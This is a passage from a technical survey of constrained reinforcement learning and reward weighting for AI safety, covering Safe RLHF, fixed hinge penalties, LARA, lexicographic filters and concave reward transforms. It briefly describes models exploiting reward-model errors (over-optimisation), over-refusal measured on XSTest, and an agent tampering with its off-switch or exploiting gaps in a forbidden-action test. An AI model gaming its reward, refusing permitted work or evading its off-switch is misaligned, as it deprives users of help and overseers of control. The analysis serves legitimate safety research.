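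Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam et al., 2017) computes a new multiplier at every update, so there is no accumulated λ to overshoot. It is a trust-region method, which picks each new policy from a small region around the current one. Within that region, it uses linear approximations of reward and cost to look for the best policy that meets the budget.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared the two approaches in 2019 when they introduced Safety Gym, using a budget of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. Standard algorithms with a learned λ came closer to the budget than Constrained Policy Optimization, which exceeded it on most tasks because of errors in its approximations. The result surprised people because Constrained Policy Optimization, a trust-region method, has the stronger theory. It also made the simple learned weight a standard baseline.

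### Separate models for help and harm

Developers usually train language models to give the answers people prefer through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its original version. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a second model to measure harm and a learned weight to balance harm against reward.

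Dai and colleagues began by asking annotators to rank answers separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness, and to label whether each answer was free of risk in 14 categories. With a single overall ranking, annotators have to decide how to trade the two off. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. Annotators agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent on a single overall ranking.

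The reward model r is trained on the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model c is trained on the harmlessness rankings and the labels. The labels push the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. In most of the earlier examples, the cost term never falls below zero. Here it can, so when λc is subtracted, an answer that is already safe still gains by becoming safer, as with the speed charge with a refund.

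Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues require only that the average cost plus a margin d be at most zero. Training alternates between improving the language model and updating the penalty weight λ.

They put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this process. The share of its answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent. On the Elo scale, which converts head-to-head comparisons into ratings, human judges rated the final model 364 points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Those gaps correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. The learned weight doesn't account for all of the improvement, because each round also used new preference data and new reward and cost models, and from the second round on, researchers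 added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the model.

A separate test compared the learned weight with seven fixed ones, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.01 and 0.5 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the learned weight.

This is good evidence against applying the same fixed weight at every level of harm, but not against fixed penalties in general. The fixed-weight models were rewarded for extra harmlessness throughout training. The learned λ fell once the average answer was safe enough, which shrank that reward. A fixed penalty that stops at the safety threshold would also have removed the reward, but Dai and colleagues didn't test one.

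### How safe answers can offset harmful ones

A budget of zero rules out every violation if the cost can't be negative, but Safe RLHF's cost is signed, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 and one set of weapon instructions with a cost of 9 average zero, which meets the constraint when d = 0. A margin of 0.5 lowers the highest cost allowed for the tenth answer from 9 to 4. If the other nine answers become blander, so that each costs −1.5, that limit rises back to 8.5.

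Learning λ during training doesn't ensure that the model stops giving a rare harmful answer, because λ responds only to the average constraint cost. Once that average is under the limit, λ falls, even if the model still gives the harmful answer.

The designer could replace negative costs with zero before averaging. The average in the first case would then be 0.9, and no number of polite refusals could bring it to zero. But the budget would have to be slightly above zero, because with a budget of exactly zero the excess could never be negative, so λ could rise but never fall.

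In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a constraint on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures, and point to two other methods from their group. One replaces the constraint on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. The other constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a low average can't mask a few very harmful answers.

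### Weights for several reward models

The same method can balance several reward models that measure different qualities of an answer. Moskovitz and colleagues used it to address over-optimisation, where training pushes a reward model's score so high that the score no longer reflects quality.

"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" describes experiments in which GPT-2 was trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. When the model was trained on either reward alone, an independent measure of text quality rose and then fell at a turning point the paper calls a proxy point. With both rewards together, the best pair of scores differed from the two separate proxy points, so a designer can't find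 the targets by studying one reward at a time.

In the constrained version, the main objective is to keep the model close to the original, and each reward only has to reach a target score, called its proxy point. Each reward has its own learned weight, which rises while the score is below the target. If the score must be at least the target, the weight can fall to zero once the score gets there, but the score may then drift past the target as training raises the other reward's score. If the score must equal the target, the weight can become negative and pull the score back.

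Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improved the evaluation score. The score averaged other automatic measures and included no human ratings, and the model they used, GPT-2, is very small. Their method also moves the difficulty from choosing weights to choosing targets. They found the targets either by running training several times or by searching during a single run. Both approaches require repeated checks against the quality measure that the rewards are supposed to stand in for.

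The method used to limit the weight can matter. The original method kept each weight between −1 and 1 by passing an internal value through the tanh function, which flattens out near its limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that this left the weights high for too long after the model had met its constraints, and replaced tanh with a simple cut-off. With tanh, an internal value of 3 gives a weight of 0.995, and the internal value has to fall by 2.45 before the weight halves, compared with only 0.5 with a cut-off at 1.

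### Making the last policy comply

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes *Safe RLHF* as more complex and less stable to train than ordinary RLHF, because it has to fit two scoring models and then update the language model and λ together.

Li and colleagues try to make the final policy reliable by predicting where the excess is heading. Their update multiplies the step size by

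2 × current excess − previous excess

in place of the current excess. If the excess is shrinking, λ moves less. In the 30 per cent example, with the same step sizes as before and a previous excess equal to the first one, λ goes 1.4, 1.4, 1.0 and the agent takes the risky act 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time. It has settled by round 3. (These step sizes happen to suit the method very well, and others would take longer.) The correction is closely related to PID control. Added up over many rounds, the extra terms come to the step size times the current excess, which is a proportional term.

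They use almost the same problem as an illustration, with a small penalty for moving away from a reference policy that already takes the risky act 30 per cent of the time. Standard training diverged, even though the solution was identical to the reference policy. The corrected version converged.

They also prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training can choose any distribution over answers. For a neural network, they prove only that it ends up near the optimum. The distance from the optimum depends on the approximation errors and on the smallest probability that the model gives to any answer. That probability is tiny for language models. For example, an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

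In their language-model experiment, the corrected method met the safety constraint and earned more reward than the standard one. But they deliberately chose large step sizes that make standard training unstable. The experiment shows that the correction tolerates poor settings. It doesn't show how much it adds when someone has tuned the standard method well. (Their implementation also limits the size of each policy update by clipping, a rough substitute for a trust region.)

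### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispense with learning λ. They maximise

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

where λ is fixed and d is now the largest average cost allowed. This is the penalty with a kink from the speed example, also called a hinge penalty, and it gives no refund below the threshold.

They prove that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the threshold by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the threshold. The first bound holds because a policy that exceeds the threshold by more than ε scores below R − λε, which is at most zero. The best compliant policy incurs no penalty and so scores at least zero, which means the violating policy can't be the best one.

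The last step works only if the best compliant policy has a non-negative reward, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. If R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required weight under the theorem is λ = 1,000. Suppose the only compliant policy earns −10, while another policy earns 10 and exceeds the threshold by 0.015. The second policy scores 10 − 15 = −5, which beats the compliant policy's −10 even though the violation is larger than ε. Allowing for negative rewards doubles the required weight to 2R/ε, which is the dominance formula with ε in place of the smallest cost.

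The guarantee is also loose at practical weights. In this method, cost is an estimated probability of harm, between 0 and 1. With rewards between −5 and 5 and λ = 30, the corrected formula allows the average cost to exceed the threshold by a third of the whole scale. Pandit and colleagues say that they use a moderate weight chosen by experiment and don't use the value of R at all. (In the idealised case where training can choose any mixture of answers, the exact-penalty theorem gives more: once λ is above λ*, there is no violation.)

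Fixing λ doesn't remove the oscillation either, because the penalty switches on and off as the average cost crosses the threshold. In the 30 per cent example, suppose training changes p by 0.01 times the risky act's current worth. With a hinge penalty and λ = 2, p rises by one percentage point when it is at or below the limit and falls by one when it is above. This swing is much smaller than in primal-dual training, and smaller steps shrink it further. At λ = 30, p drops by 29 points each time it crosses the limit, then takes 29 rounds to climb back. The agent is usually far below the budget and uses only about half of it on average. Limiting the size of policy updates would reduce these drops, but a large fixed weight still needs small steps.

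The hinge applies to the average cost, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.5, a model incurs no penalty if half its answers have a cost of 0.05 and half have a cost of 0.95. Pandit and colleagues accept this because they expect a strict limit on every answer to make training brittle. A compromise would be to apply the hinge to each answer and average the penalties, which gives 0.225 here.

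### What the fixed penalty achieved

Pandit and colleagues changed the penalty and also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They then trained a model with each of the four combinations of penalty and cost model, and had people judge the answers.

| Cost model | Weight | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
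| Safe RLHF | Learned | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, with hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Learned | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed, with hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe answers by about 6 percentage points with Safe RLHF's cost model and about 18 with the new classifier. The choice of cost model made a larger difference than the fixed penalty in each case, so the results support better measurement of harm at least as much as they support a fixed weight. The prompts probably favour the new classifier, because they came from the collection that Pandit and colleagues built to train and test it.

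On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new method's answers to Safe RLHF's 54 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness, counting ties as half. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, the new method gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. Pandit and colleagues scored the jailbreak test with their own cost model, which the new method had been trained to satisfy.

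The penalty was also tested on individual answers. The model generates ten answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward after subtracting λ times any excess cost. Each answer is penalized separately, so one answer's low cost cannot offset another's excess cost. A human expert judged 76 of 80 selected answers safe, compared with 49 of 80 for Safe RLHF under the same selection rule.

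### Choosing the weight after training

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and choose λ afterwards. Their method, LARA, works with systems that generate several answers and return the one with the highest r − λc. It needs a reward model, a cost model, a budget and a small set of sample prompts.

LARA finds λ by calculating what the average cost would be if the model's answers were reweighted. The reweighting multiplies the probability of each answer by e^((r − λc)/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger β keeps the result closer to the original model. Raising λ never increases the average cost under this reweighting, so a search that repeatedly halves the range of λ can find the value at which the cost meets the budget.

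Suppose the model gives the risky answer from the running example half the time, and β = 0.5. At λ = 1, both answers have a net value of zero, so the share of risky answers stays at 50 per cent. The share is 27 per cent at λ = 1.5 and 38 per cent at 1.25, and the search converges on 1.42, where the share is 30 per cent. The search doesn't oscillate, because the model doesn't change while it runs. A fixed weight also produces the exact mixture, which was impossible without β. The pull towards the original model creates diminishing returns, so the share falls smoothly as λ rises instead of jumping from 100 per cent to zero.

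In tests on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search gave λ* = 0.6. Smaller weights exceeded the budget. A weight of 2.0 reduced helpfulness noticeably and harm only slightly, according to scoring models from the Safe RLHF project. Safe RLHF itself, which retrains the model, had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Ratings from a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, showed almost no difference between weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. A judge that merges the two qualities would miss a trade-off between them. That is plausible, but it is also possible that selecting answers by one cost model mainly improves the score from another cost model with similar training data, without making the answers much safer. Human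 ratings could distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment did not include any.

The theory is little help in deciding how many samples the search needs. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β = 1 and the search goes up to λ = 2, bringing just one of the error terms in the guarantee below 0.1 would take about 670 billion sampled answers per prompt. The guarantee covers the worst case, though, and the experiments worked with a small sample. A more practical worry is that λ depends on the prompts, so a weight chosen on ordinary questions may be too low for users who ask for more dangerous things. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the search on resampled prompts and using one of the higher results, but they don't analyse how well this works.

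### A larger weight magnifies errors in the cost model

Safe RLHF, the fixed-penalty method and LARA all multiply λ by a learned estimate of harm. If the estimate is off by e, the utility is off by λe. An error of 0.3 shifts the utility by 0.18 at λ = 0.6 and by 9 at λ = 30. Safe RLHF divides the utility by 1 + λ, which stops it from growing with λ, but the error still grows relative to the reward.

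This can turn good answers into refusals. Suppose a helpful, harmless answer has a reward of 5, but the cost model wrongly gives it a cost of 0.3. A refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of zero. The helpful answer scores higher as long as λ is below 13.3, and above that the refusal does. Errors in the other direction are worse, because if the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of zero, no value of λ will prevent that answer.

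Consistent errors in the cost model are a further problem for a learned weight. If the model overestimates every answer's cost by 0.5, the error changes no rankings under a fixed weight, since every answer loses the same amount. But in primal-dual training, the error can push the measured cost over its limit, which raises λ, perhaps without end if no policy can bring the measured cost down far enough.

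Dai and colleagues report that their Safe RLHF cost model classified about 86 per cent of test answers correctly as safe or harmful. Pandit and colleagues tested a Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from the same project. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe, for an overall accuracy of 58 per cent. Their own classifier, trained on the same data for this test, misclassified 22 safe answers and 8 unsafe ones. The two figures for Safe RLHF are hard to reconcile unless the tests used different versions of the model or different cut-offs.

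Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to alarming words. In one example, the Safe RLHF model marked a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". When the model makes this kind of error, raising λ would discourage the model being trained from refusing a harmful request.

They also argue that ranking is the wrong way to learn costs. When annotators compare two safe answers, they have to mark one as more harmful, which pushes its cost up. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels, and in their worked example a safe answer ends up with a cost of +0.1. The loss that Dai and colleagues published doesn't have this imbalance, because each comparison also includes the labels of both answers. With as many labels as comparisons, the same example gives a cost of −0.45, which is on the safe side. The false alarms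 may be real, but this argument doesn't explain them. Dai and colleagues' own results favored ranking over classification, since harmlessness improved much less when the cost came from a classifier than when it came from their ranking-based model.

The evidence that larger weights make language models refuse too much is indirect. When Pandit and colleagues raised the weight to 30, from a range of 3 to 10, every answer fell on the safe side of their threshold, but many had low helpfulness scores. They didn't count how many of those were refusals. They also had people check the finished models on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. The model trained with the fixed penalty handled 225 of the harmless prompts correctly and refused 191 of the harmful ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. A fixed penalty therefore doesn't have to cause more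 needless refusals than a learned weight. Running the same test on models trained at several values of λ would show the weight at which needless refusals begin.

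## What can be used instead of a very large weight?

A very large weight magnifies errors in the cost estimate, slows learning, and still fails if the reward has no upper limit. A designer can instead compare options on each goal in order of priority without adding the scores, transform the scores before adding them, or remove forbidden actions from the agent's options. These methods don't need a large weight, but someone still has to choose a threshold, a unit of measurement or a test for violations.

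### Comparing goals in order

A lexicographic agent keeps a separate score for each goal. It finds the options that do best on the top goal, discards the rest, and uses the next goal to choose among those that remain. If the delivery robot ranks unbroken vases above earnings, it prefers the careful route (no breakages, earnings of 4) to the short cut (one breakage, earnings of 10). It would still prefer the careful route if the short cut earned a million. Nobody has to know the maximum reward, because the program never adds the two scores. The method also works for goals that vary continuously, where no single score can represent a strict ranking, because the program can compare each option's list of scores one goal at a time.

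Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to agents that learn over many steps. The agent maximises the first reward, then maximises the second without reducing the first, and so on down the list. They give one family of algorithms that estimates the value of each action and another that adjusts the policy directly, and prove that both converge to policies that respect the ranking. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, point out that most theory still covers agents with one goal, and they analyse ranked rewards in a simplified, linear class of problems.

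Under a strict ranking, the smallest difference in risk overrides any benefit. Learned risk estimates almost never tie exactly, so earnings would hardly ever affect the robot's choice. If two equally safe routes had estimated risks of 1.01 and 0.99 per cent, the robot would take the second even if it paid half as much.

*LexiSafe* (2026) trains an agent from recorded data in phases, one for each goal in order of priority. In one test the goals were avoiding crashes, controlling speed and earning reward. The paper reports that the results followed the chosen order, both when avoiding crashes ranked above controlling speed and when it ranked below. A weighted sum of the same goals, tested for comparison, needed a separate and delicate search for weights on each task.

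### Good enough on the top goal

A threshold stops tiny differences from deciding everything. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which deals with agents that follow norms, sets out the procedure:

1. Start with every action available in the current situation.
2. Keep those whose estimated value on the top goal reaches its threshold. If none does, keep only the best on that goal.
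3. Repeat with the next goal, using only the actions that are left.

Suppose the robot's threshold is a 5 per cent risk of a breakage. This rules out the short cut, which has a 50 per cent risk, but allows the depot and the careful route, which has a 1 per cent risk. The robot then takes the careful route because it earns more than the depot.

But the robot gains nothing by reducing risk below the threshold. It would choose a route with a risk of 4.9 per cent and earnings of 4.01 over one with no risk and earnings of 4. It would refuse a route with a risk of 5.1 per cent, whatever the fee. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* treats the threshold as the more controversial part of the method because its value may be somewhat arbitrary. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), several of these methods also need thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge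 and repeated tuning. A designer who switches to these methods to avoid choosing λ may therefore have to do much the same work to choose a threshold.

Filtering also requires the program to score every action in turn, which is impossible if the action is continuous, such as a steering angle. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) addresses such problems with projection, and *LPPG-RL* develops the idea without hand-tuned thresholds. In its simplest form, projection removes the part of a policy update that would harm safety. Suppose a policy has two parameters, safety improves as the first one rises, and the quickest way to raise earnings is to move the parameters in the direction (−1, 1). Removing the part that harms safety leaves (0, 1), which still raises earnings and leaves safety unchanged, at least for small steps.

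A threshold built into a single reward can score worse results above better ones. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose research ideas and scores each idea on nine yes-or-no items, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. The paper calls this lexicographic, but the published formula gives a perfect idea a reward of 5, while an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones gets 7. The formula would avoid this reversal if it counted secondary items only after an idea had met the primary ones, and added them to the primary total.

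### Thresholds for low-impact agents

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), by Vamplew and colleagues, gives an agent separate rewards for its task and for its impact on the world. The impact reward at each step is the change in damage since the previous step. If opening a door counts as −1, closing it counts as +1, so an agent that undoes its changes ends with an impact of zero. One version of the agent has a threshold on impact and maximises the task reward only among actions that meet it.

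This agent can stall while it learns. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) describes how random exploration can take the agent into a situation where every action that would finish the task carries too much risk, so it stops doing anything useful. In one of the paper's tasks, some runs made no progress on the main reward from about episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000, once the agent explored less.

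### Making losses grow faster than gains

Smith and colleagues wanted an agent that always gives some weight to both goals. They pass each goal's score through a concave function, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before, and then add the results. Their main version, called SFELLA, uses

f(x) = ln(x + 1) for gains (x > 0)

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for losses (x ≤ 0)

For the delivery robot, the careful route scores ln 5 = 1.61. The short cut scores ln 11 = 2.40 for its earnings and 1 − e = −1.72 for the broken vase, a total of 0.68. The robot therefore takes the careful route. With a plain sum and λ = 1, it would take the short cut, which would score 9 against 4 for the careful route.

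The reward needed to make up for a loss grows extremely quickly:

| Loss on the safety goal | Task reward that offsets it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | About 194 million |

A large enough gain can offset any loss, because the logarithm has no maximum. A second version, ELA, uses 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well, so a gain can never count for more than 1. No task reward can then make up for a safety loss above ln 2, or about 0.69. The drawback is that ELA gives the agent little incentive to pursue large gains. When Smith and colleagues made gold 16 times as valuable in a task with food, drink and gold, an agent equivalent to ELA spent 40 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold, compared with 258 for SFELLA.

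A third version, SEBA, leaves the task reward as it is and squares the safety loss. As with the squared speeding penalty, very small violations are barely penalized. Its safety measure can also be the distance from a set-point, such as an ideal temperature, so that too much is as bad as too little. A later research agenda extends this to many human needs and gives other goals diminishing returns, so that the agent moves on once it has enough. This approach depends on choosing the right set-points, and anyone who can push a measured value out of range can influence what the agent does.

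### Units and averages

The exponential makes the choice very sensitive to the unit of damage. If the designer records a broken vase as 0.1 instead of 1, the short cut scores 2.40 − 0.11 = 2.29 and wins. Offsetting a loss of 3 takes a reward of 194 million, but if the loss is recorded as 0.3, it takes only 0.42. With a linear weight, the same change of units would reduce the penalty to a tenth. The logarithm makes the choice fairly insensitive to the scale of the task reward. If all the earnings are multiplied by 10, the careful route still wins, by 3.71 to 2.90.

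The result also depends on whether the program averages before or after applying the function. In the main experiments, Smith and colleagues applied it to Q-values, which estimate the total an agent can expect after taking an action. Suppose an act has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 3. The expected loss is 0.3, which the function turns into −0.35, so a gain of 0.5, which it turns into 0.41, is enough to justify the risk. If the program applied the function to each possible outcome first, the average would be −1.91, and the agent would refuse. Averaging first therefore greatly understates the severity of rare disasters, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to avoid risk.

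Applying the function to the reward at each step has a different problem, because it penalizes ten losses of 0.3 much less than one loss of 3. After the transformation, the ten small losses add up to 3.5 and the large one counts as 19.1. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tried this version in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. SFELLA lost its advantage over the threshold on the task where it had done best, and did much worse than the threshold on another.

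### A comparison with ordinary weights

The main experiments used four small gridworlds. In two, the agent delivers bottles and may drop some; dropped bottles break in one and can be picked up again in the other. In Sokoban, the agent has to avoid pushing a box into a corner, as in the relative reachability tests. In Doors, it can save time by leaving doors open. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the experimenters repeated every run 100 times. The table gives scores after training, with the average during training in brackets. The scores account for lasting damage that the agent's task reward leaves out.

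| Task | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 100 | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 (1.5) | 36.0 (6.1) | 36.0 (6.5) | 36.0 (1.8) |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 (28.8) | 43.6 (27.4) | 43.6 (28.0) | 43.6 (27.1) |
| Doors | 25.0 (−0.5) | 43.0 (4.0) | 43.0 (4.4) | 43.0 (3.9) |
| Sokoban | −4.0 (−15.0) | 40.0 (10.9) | 4.4 (−10.3) | 40.0 (10.8) |

Smith and colleagues emphasise that SFELLA learned faster than the threshold on three of the four tasks. It did badly on Sokoban, where it reached the best score only when they multiplied the impact reward by 10 or 100, or divided the task reward by 100. But multiplying the impact reward by 100 was too much on breakable bottles, where the average during training fell to −3.5. SFELLA was much less sensitive to changes in the task reward, as expected from the logarithm.

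The second column matters more to a designer who is deciding whether to give up on weights. It comes from the same tests of scale, because multiplying the impact reward by 100 in a plain sum is the same as setting λ = 100. That weight matched the threshold after training on every task and scored slightly higher during training. A weight of 1 was too small. In Doors, for example, leaving the doors open saves two steps worth 1 point each and has an impact of 1, so λ has to be above 2. The weight of 100 was chosen with hindsight from a handful of settings, but the threshold had also been tuned for these tasks. The reward for success is at most 50 in all four tasks, so they don't test the case where any weight must fail because the reward has no limit.

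To find out why SFELLA learned quickly, Smith and colleagues rounded its impact values before transforming them. On breakable bottles, its average during training fell from 6.6 with rounding to the nearest 0.01 to 4.1 at the nearest 1 and 1.4 at the nearest 100. This supports their explanation that the agent benefits from responding to every small change, whereas with a threshold, changes that don't cross it have no effect.

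When an agent has many goals, every useful act may cause a loss on at least one of them, and concave functions magnify those losses. Doing nothing can then score best. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when it would choose an act under a plain sum but not under the concave total, and it has no other useful plan.

### Adding the chances of being good enough

Language-model developers face a similar problem when they combine a reward for helpfulness with one for harmlessness. If they simply add the two, an extremely high reward for helpfulness can make up for a low one for harmlessness. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) limit how much each reward can contribute before adding them.

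They start from how these reward models work. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If an answer has a reward of r and a reference answer has a reward of r_ref, people prefer the first with probability

σ(r − r_ref) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference, and they replace its reward with the logarithm of the probability that it is good. The new reward is always below zero. It falls roughly in line with the original reward when an answer is much worse than the reference, and levels off when the answer is much better.

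Adding the logarithms of two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless, so it behaves like a logical AND. The first two rows of the table use numbers from the paper.

| Answer | Chance of being helpful enough | Chance of being harmless enough | Sum of original rewards, relative to the references | Chance of both |
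|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 90% | 90% | 4.4 | 81% |
| Very harmless, less helpful | 45% | 99% | 4.4 | 45% |
| Detailed but harmful | 99% | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Refusal | 0.1% | 50% | −6.9 | 0.05% |

The first two answers tie under the original rewards, but the new sum clearly favours the first. With the new sum, harmlessness can also outweigh helpfulness without a large weight. An answer that matches both references has a 25 per cent chance of being both helpful enough and harmless enough, so it beats any answer with less than a 25 per cent chance of being harmless enough, however helpful that answer is.

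But an AND treats the two goals alike. If the only choices are the last two answers in the table, the harmful one is favoured by about 20 to 1, because the refusal is even less likely to be helpful enough than the harmful answer is to be harmless enough. The designer can change this by lowering the helpfulness reference. Lowering it by 8 units of reward gives the refusal a 37 per cent chance of meeting both standards, while the harmful answer's chance stays at 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues say that the references act as weights, so the designer still has to choose how to trade off the two goals.

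The independence assumption can also fail. If half of all judges find an answer helpful and the other half find it harmless, the formula gives a 25 per cent chance that a judge finds it both, even though no judge would.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared their method with the best of nine weighted sums. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model rated it above the original model's median answer on both qualities. Their method won more often however far training had moved the model from its starting point. It also won more often when they left the model unchanged and only picked the best of up to 191 answers. They credit the early gains to the AND effect, because a model that has barely changed has had little chance to exploit errors in the rewards.

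After more training, the gap became much wider because the weighted sum led the model to exploit those errors. In separate tests with one reward at a time, models trained on the original helpfulness reward overused lists, and those trained on the original harmlessness reward too often advised users to consult a professional. The transformed reward reduced both habits. It flattens out for answers that are already good, so a doubtful improvement adds little to the reward. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent can make the trained model ten times as likely to give it under the original reward, but only 1 per cent more likely under the transformed one.

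In a test on helpfulness alone, using a reference of zero for every prompt, instead of a separate reference for each, gave worse results than no transformation. The reward model used to evaluate the combined results was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

### Taking actions off the list

The most direct alternative is to delete forbidden actions and let the agent choose among the rest. If the robot's program removes the shortcut, the robot takes the careful route whether the reward for the shortcut is 10 or 10 million. The agent never trades reward against a penalty, so the designer doesn't need a maximum reward or a weight.

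The program does need a reliable test of which actions are forbidden. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, the only expert knowledge its strict lexicographic method needs beyond an ordinary training setup is labels showing whether an action violates a norm. The norms are explicit rules in a database, so people can fairly easily see what the agent is meant to follow. But someone has to supply correct labels, which is much easier for "don't enter the cycle lane" than for "don't frighten anyone".

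Small errors in the test matter because the agent looks for the highest reward. Suppose ten forbidden routes all earn more reward than any permitted one, and the test misses each with an independent probability of 1 per cent. The chance that at least one passes is 9.6 per cent, and the agent will then take it. With 100 such routes, the chance is 63 per cent. An agent that can consider more plans is therefore more likely to find a mistake in the test.

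The test also has to cover actions that make a later violation unavoidable, such as driving too fast to stop in time. Sometimes every action breaks a rule, and deleting them all would leave the agent with nothing to choose. The program therefore needs a fallback, such as choosing the action with the fewest violations. The lexicographic filter already does this.

### Whether one number can carry safety

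Several of these methods keep safety and reward separate until the agent chooses an action, and researchers disagree about whether this is necessary. *Reward is Enough*, a paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that maximising a reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. It treats reward as a single number that can represent weighted combinations of goals. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue against this in a post on the Alignment Forum. They recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

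One proposal is to give the agent a separate reward for each goal, together with a function that combines them. The first argument for this over a single reward number is that some good compromises are not optimal under any set of linear weights. That is mathematically true, but it is an objection only to weighted sums, not to all single-number rewards. Once a designer has fixed a function for combining the scores, an agent that applies it is maximising one more complicated number. A strict ranking of continuous goals is the exception, because no function that returns a single number can represent it.

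Vamplew and colleagues also object to non-linear functions in a single reward. Suppose the robot should maximise earnings as long as it breaks no more than one vase in a day. Nobody knows whether it has met the limit until the day ends, so they expect it to receive no reward until then, and rare rewards slow learning. If rewards aren't discounted, the program can avoid this delay by calculating what the day would score if it ended now and rewarding the robot for each change in that score. If the score goes from 0 to 4, then to 8, and then to −100 after a second breakage, the rewards are 4, 4 and −108, which add up to the correct total. The robot has to remember how many vases it has broken, or it can't predict the −108. A single number can therefore still express this goal, and the difficulty is in designing the reward and the robot's memory.

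Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate scores are practical when preferences change. Suppose the robot has learned that the short cut earns 10 and breaks one vase, and the careful route earns 4 and breaks none. If the operator raises λ from 5 to 11, the robot can switch routes immediately. An agent that has learned only the combined scores, 5 and 4, can't work out the new ones and has to learn again. Separate scores also let people check which goal led to a decision. The agent may still need some retraining, because its stored values assume that it will keep behaving as it did before the change. They therefore favour agents that learn several policies at once, although they accept that this generally takes more computation.

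The argument for improving the reward function is that many safety problems come from what designers leave out of it. A designer who worries that the robot will tamper with its off-switch can attach a sensor to the switch and add a term for its reading. The term works either within a single reward or as a separate one, but the designer has to think of it first. Vamplew and colleagues report that a safe policy was sometimes much harder and slower to find with a single reward in their work on side effects. This is evidence about how easy the two designs are to tune, and the results with λ = 100 suggest that ease of tuning depends on the task.
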